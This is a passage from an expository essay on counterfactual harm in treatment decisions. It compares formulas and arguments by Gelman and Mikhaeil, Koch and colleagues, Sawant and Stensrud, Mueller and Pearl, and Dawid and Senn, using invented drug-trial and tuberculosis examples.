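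| 0.5(1 − a)b − a(1 − b) | 0.5, −1 or 0 | −1/21 |

Gelman and Mikhaeil use the first formula, and Koch and colleagues discuss the other two. The formulas agree when the outcomes are definite, but when the outcomes are probabilities, the first two favor switching and the third does not. The third repeats the original calculation, because (1 − a)b is the probability of dying with the old gun and living with the new one if the two outcomes are independent. The original scoring doesn't determine which formula to use, so Gelman and Mikhaeil need a further reason for theirs. Their reason is that a player whose chance of living goes up has not been harmed, but this judgment about harm doesn't follow from the mathematics.

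Koch and colleagues also object that averaging first removes the asymmetry it was supposed to preserve. Under either of the first two formulas, the player should switch whenever b is greater than a, and changing the 0.5 to 0.01 would not change this advice. They prove that with two options, under mild conditions, a rule that scores each option by its own chance alone always gives the same recommendation.

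This is right about the guns, where everyone has the same chances. But their proof uses one pair of chances for the whole population, or for each recorded type of patient. Gelman and Mikhaeil want to average over luck within each person and still apply the asymmetry between people. Their headache patients would be an example if a new treatment helped some migraine patients but worked less often for everyone else.

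In the invented trial, suppose the drug raises the chance of recovery from 0.05 to 0.95 for half of the patients and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.25 for the other half. The recovery rates are still 40% without the drug and 60% with it. The first formula gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for each patient in the first half and −0.5 for each in the second, for an average of −0.025. A doctor who uses this formula should therefore withhold the drug, even though it would add 20 recoveries per 100 patients. If the drug raised everyone's chance from 0.4 to 0.6, the average would be 0.1 and the doctor should give it.

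The asymmetry therefore still matters in the stochastic model when the drug lowers some people's chances. Missing information is also still a problem, because the trial can't distinguish these two cases, though repeated treatment sometimes could.

Koch and colleagues also show that averaging first can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a patient gets the drug. In situation P she lives but would have died without it, and in situation Q she dies but would have lived without it. They use a version of the second formula in which the drug scores 0.5 if it raises her chance of living and 0 otherwise, so P is better than Q. Under the axiom, a 40% chance of P and a 60% chance of Q should then be better than Q for certain. But in this mixture her chance of living is 0.6 without the drug and 0.4 with it, so the drug scores 0, the same as in Q.

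The example depends on which formula is used. Gelman and Mikhaeil's formula gives the drug a score of −0.2 in the mixture and −1 for certain harm, which is the right order. For a single pair of chances, their formula ranks cases in the same order as the difference b − a, so it satisfies the axiom, but only because the asymmetry has no effect. When chances differ between people, a defender can use Koch and colleagues' solution and describe each gamble by the pair of chances that every patient would get. The average score then meets the four conditions.

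### Three treatments for tuberculosis

With more than two treatments, counting who does better can lead in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that may become active later. They rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
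|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 are cured, with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 are cured, without side effects (6) |

Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment. These are the half whom strong antibiotics would cure and any who would get resistant tuberculosis with them but die untreated. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, and between 2/3 and 5/6 do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switches to the treatment that helps at least as many patients as it harms would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

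The circle arises because the rule ignores how much better or worse each patient does. Saving a patient from death counts the same as sparing a cured patient some nausea. Sawant and Stensrud recommend giving each outcome a utility and comparing averages, which can't go in a circle. The utilities are still difficult to choose. If death is worth 0, the three forms of tuberculosis 3 to 5, and the cures 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. Another scale with the same ranking of outcomes exactly reverses the order of the treatments.

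If harm counts between one and two times as much as benefit, we can't tell from the trial of strong antibiotics whether to use them. If harm counts more than twice as much, the doctor should leave the patient untreated.

Koch and colleagues reply that Sawant and Stensrud treat one decision as three separate ones. A doctor who scores all three treatments together gets a ranking without a circle. Suppose that each treatment's score is the number of other treatments under which the patient would do worse, and that the patient's three outcomes are independent. The average scores are 1.11 for no treatment, 1.00 for strong antibiotics and 0.89 for weak ones. A doctor following this ranking would leave untreated an infection that kills one patient in six within a year. If weak antibiotics did not exist, the same scoring would favor strong antibiotics over no treatment. Koch and colleagues accept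 that a preference between two treatments may depend on which other treatments exist.

A better counterfactual utility could account for the size of each benefit. The example is therefore a good argument against counting winners and losers, but not against every utility that depends on unrealized outcomes.

### Personalized treatment

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue that the average effect is the wrong basis for decisions about an individual. In their example trial, 49% of patients recovered with a drug and 21% without it, and these rates were the same for men and women. In a later survey, 70% of each sex chose the drug. Among men, 70% of those who chose it recovered, as did 70% of those who didn't. Among women, 27% of those who chose it recovered, compared with 70% of those who didn't.

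The men who chose the drug and recovered make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. That is the same share that would recover if all men took it, so no man who avoided it would have recovered with it. The men who avoided the drug and recovered make up 21%, the same share that would recover if no man took it, so no man who chose it would have recovered without it. The drug would therefore save 49% of men and kill 21%. By the same reasoning, it would save 28% of women and kill none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take the drug without hesitation and that men have reason to worry. As with Mr. A's painkiller, the conclusion also holds in the stochastic model.

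Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". A doctor who requires benefit to be more than three times as likely as harm treats no men, because treatment benefits 49% of them and harms 21%. Only 21% of the men then recover, while 49% would recover with treatment. In a large population, treating according to the average effect produces more recoveries than any other rule based on the same information. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how choosing fewer recoveries could be ethical.

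They also show that a doctor who knew what each man would choose for himself would have no dilemma. The doctor should give the drug only to men who want it, and 70% would then recover. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the drug lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would choose it and raises it by 70 points among men who would not. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, prove in general that a trial and a survey together reveal that a treatment harms some individuals exactly when they reveal a harmful average effect among people who would choose the treatment or among people who would not. Researchers can therefore detect the harm without referring to two outcomes of the same person.

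Mueller and Pearl were right that the survey contains important information that the trial lacks, even if counterfactuals aren't necessary to find it. But the method requires people in the trial and in the survey to be alike and to respond in the same way, which Dawid and Senn think is unrealistic. They cite TARGET, a large arthritis study in which some centers compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical rules. The patients in the two parts still differed at the start, and their results differed even among those who got lumiracoxib. A trial and a survey are likely to differ much more. Mueller and Pearl themselves note that clinicians rarely assume that people respond alike inside and outside a trial.

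### Whether it matters who would have died

Another of Mueller and Pearl's examples illustrates the disagreement over values. In a trial, 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% without it. The drug also relieves pain temporarily. It may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. Mueller and Pearl think that in the second case, patients who don't badly need pain relief would be frightened off, while desperate patients might see some hope.

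A patient who cares only about surviving and avoiding pain should take the drug in both cases. Her risk of death is 10% whether or not she takes it, and the drug relieves her pain. She would refuse it in the second case only if she also minded dying from the drug more than dying from her illness. Dawid and Senn would not let this preference override the number of recoveries. Koch and colleagues think statisticians should work out the best decision for whatever utility the decision-maker brings, rather than tell people what to value.

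Stochastic outcomes add a third case, in which every patient has a 10% chance of dying with or without the drug. If each patient's two outcomes are independent, 9% would die only with the drug and 9% only without it. If we count these as killings and rescues and give harm extra weight, the drug gets a negative score, even though it changes nobody's chance of survival. A patient's fear of being killed by the drug makes more sense in the second case, where the drug is fatal to some people, than in the third.

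A doctor can ask a patient how much she would mind dying from the treatment, but a health service choosing one drug for thousands of people can't follow each person's preference. Any extra weight it gives to avoiding harm may prevent some of them from recovering.
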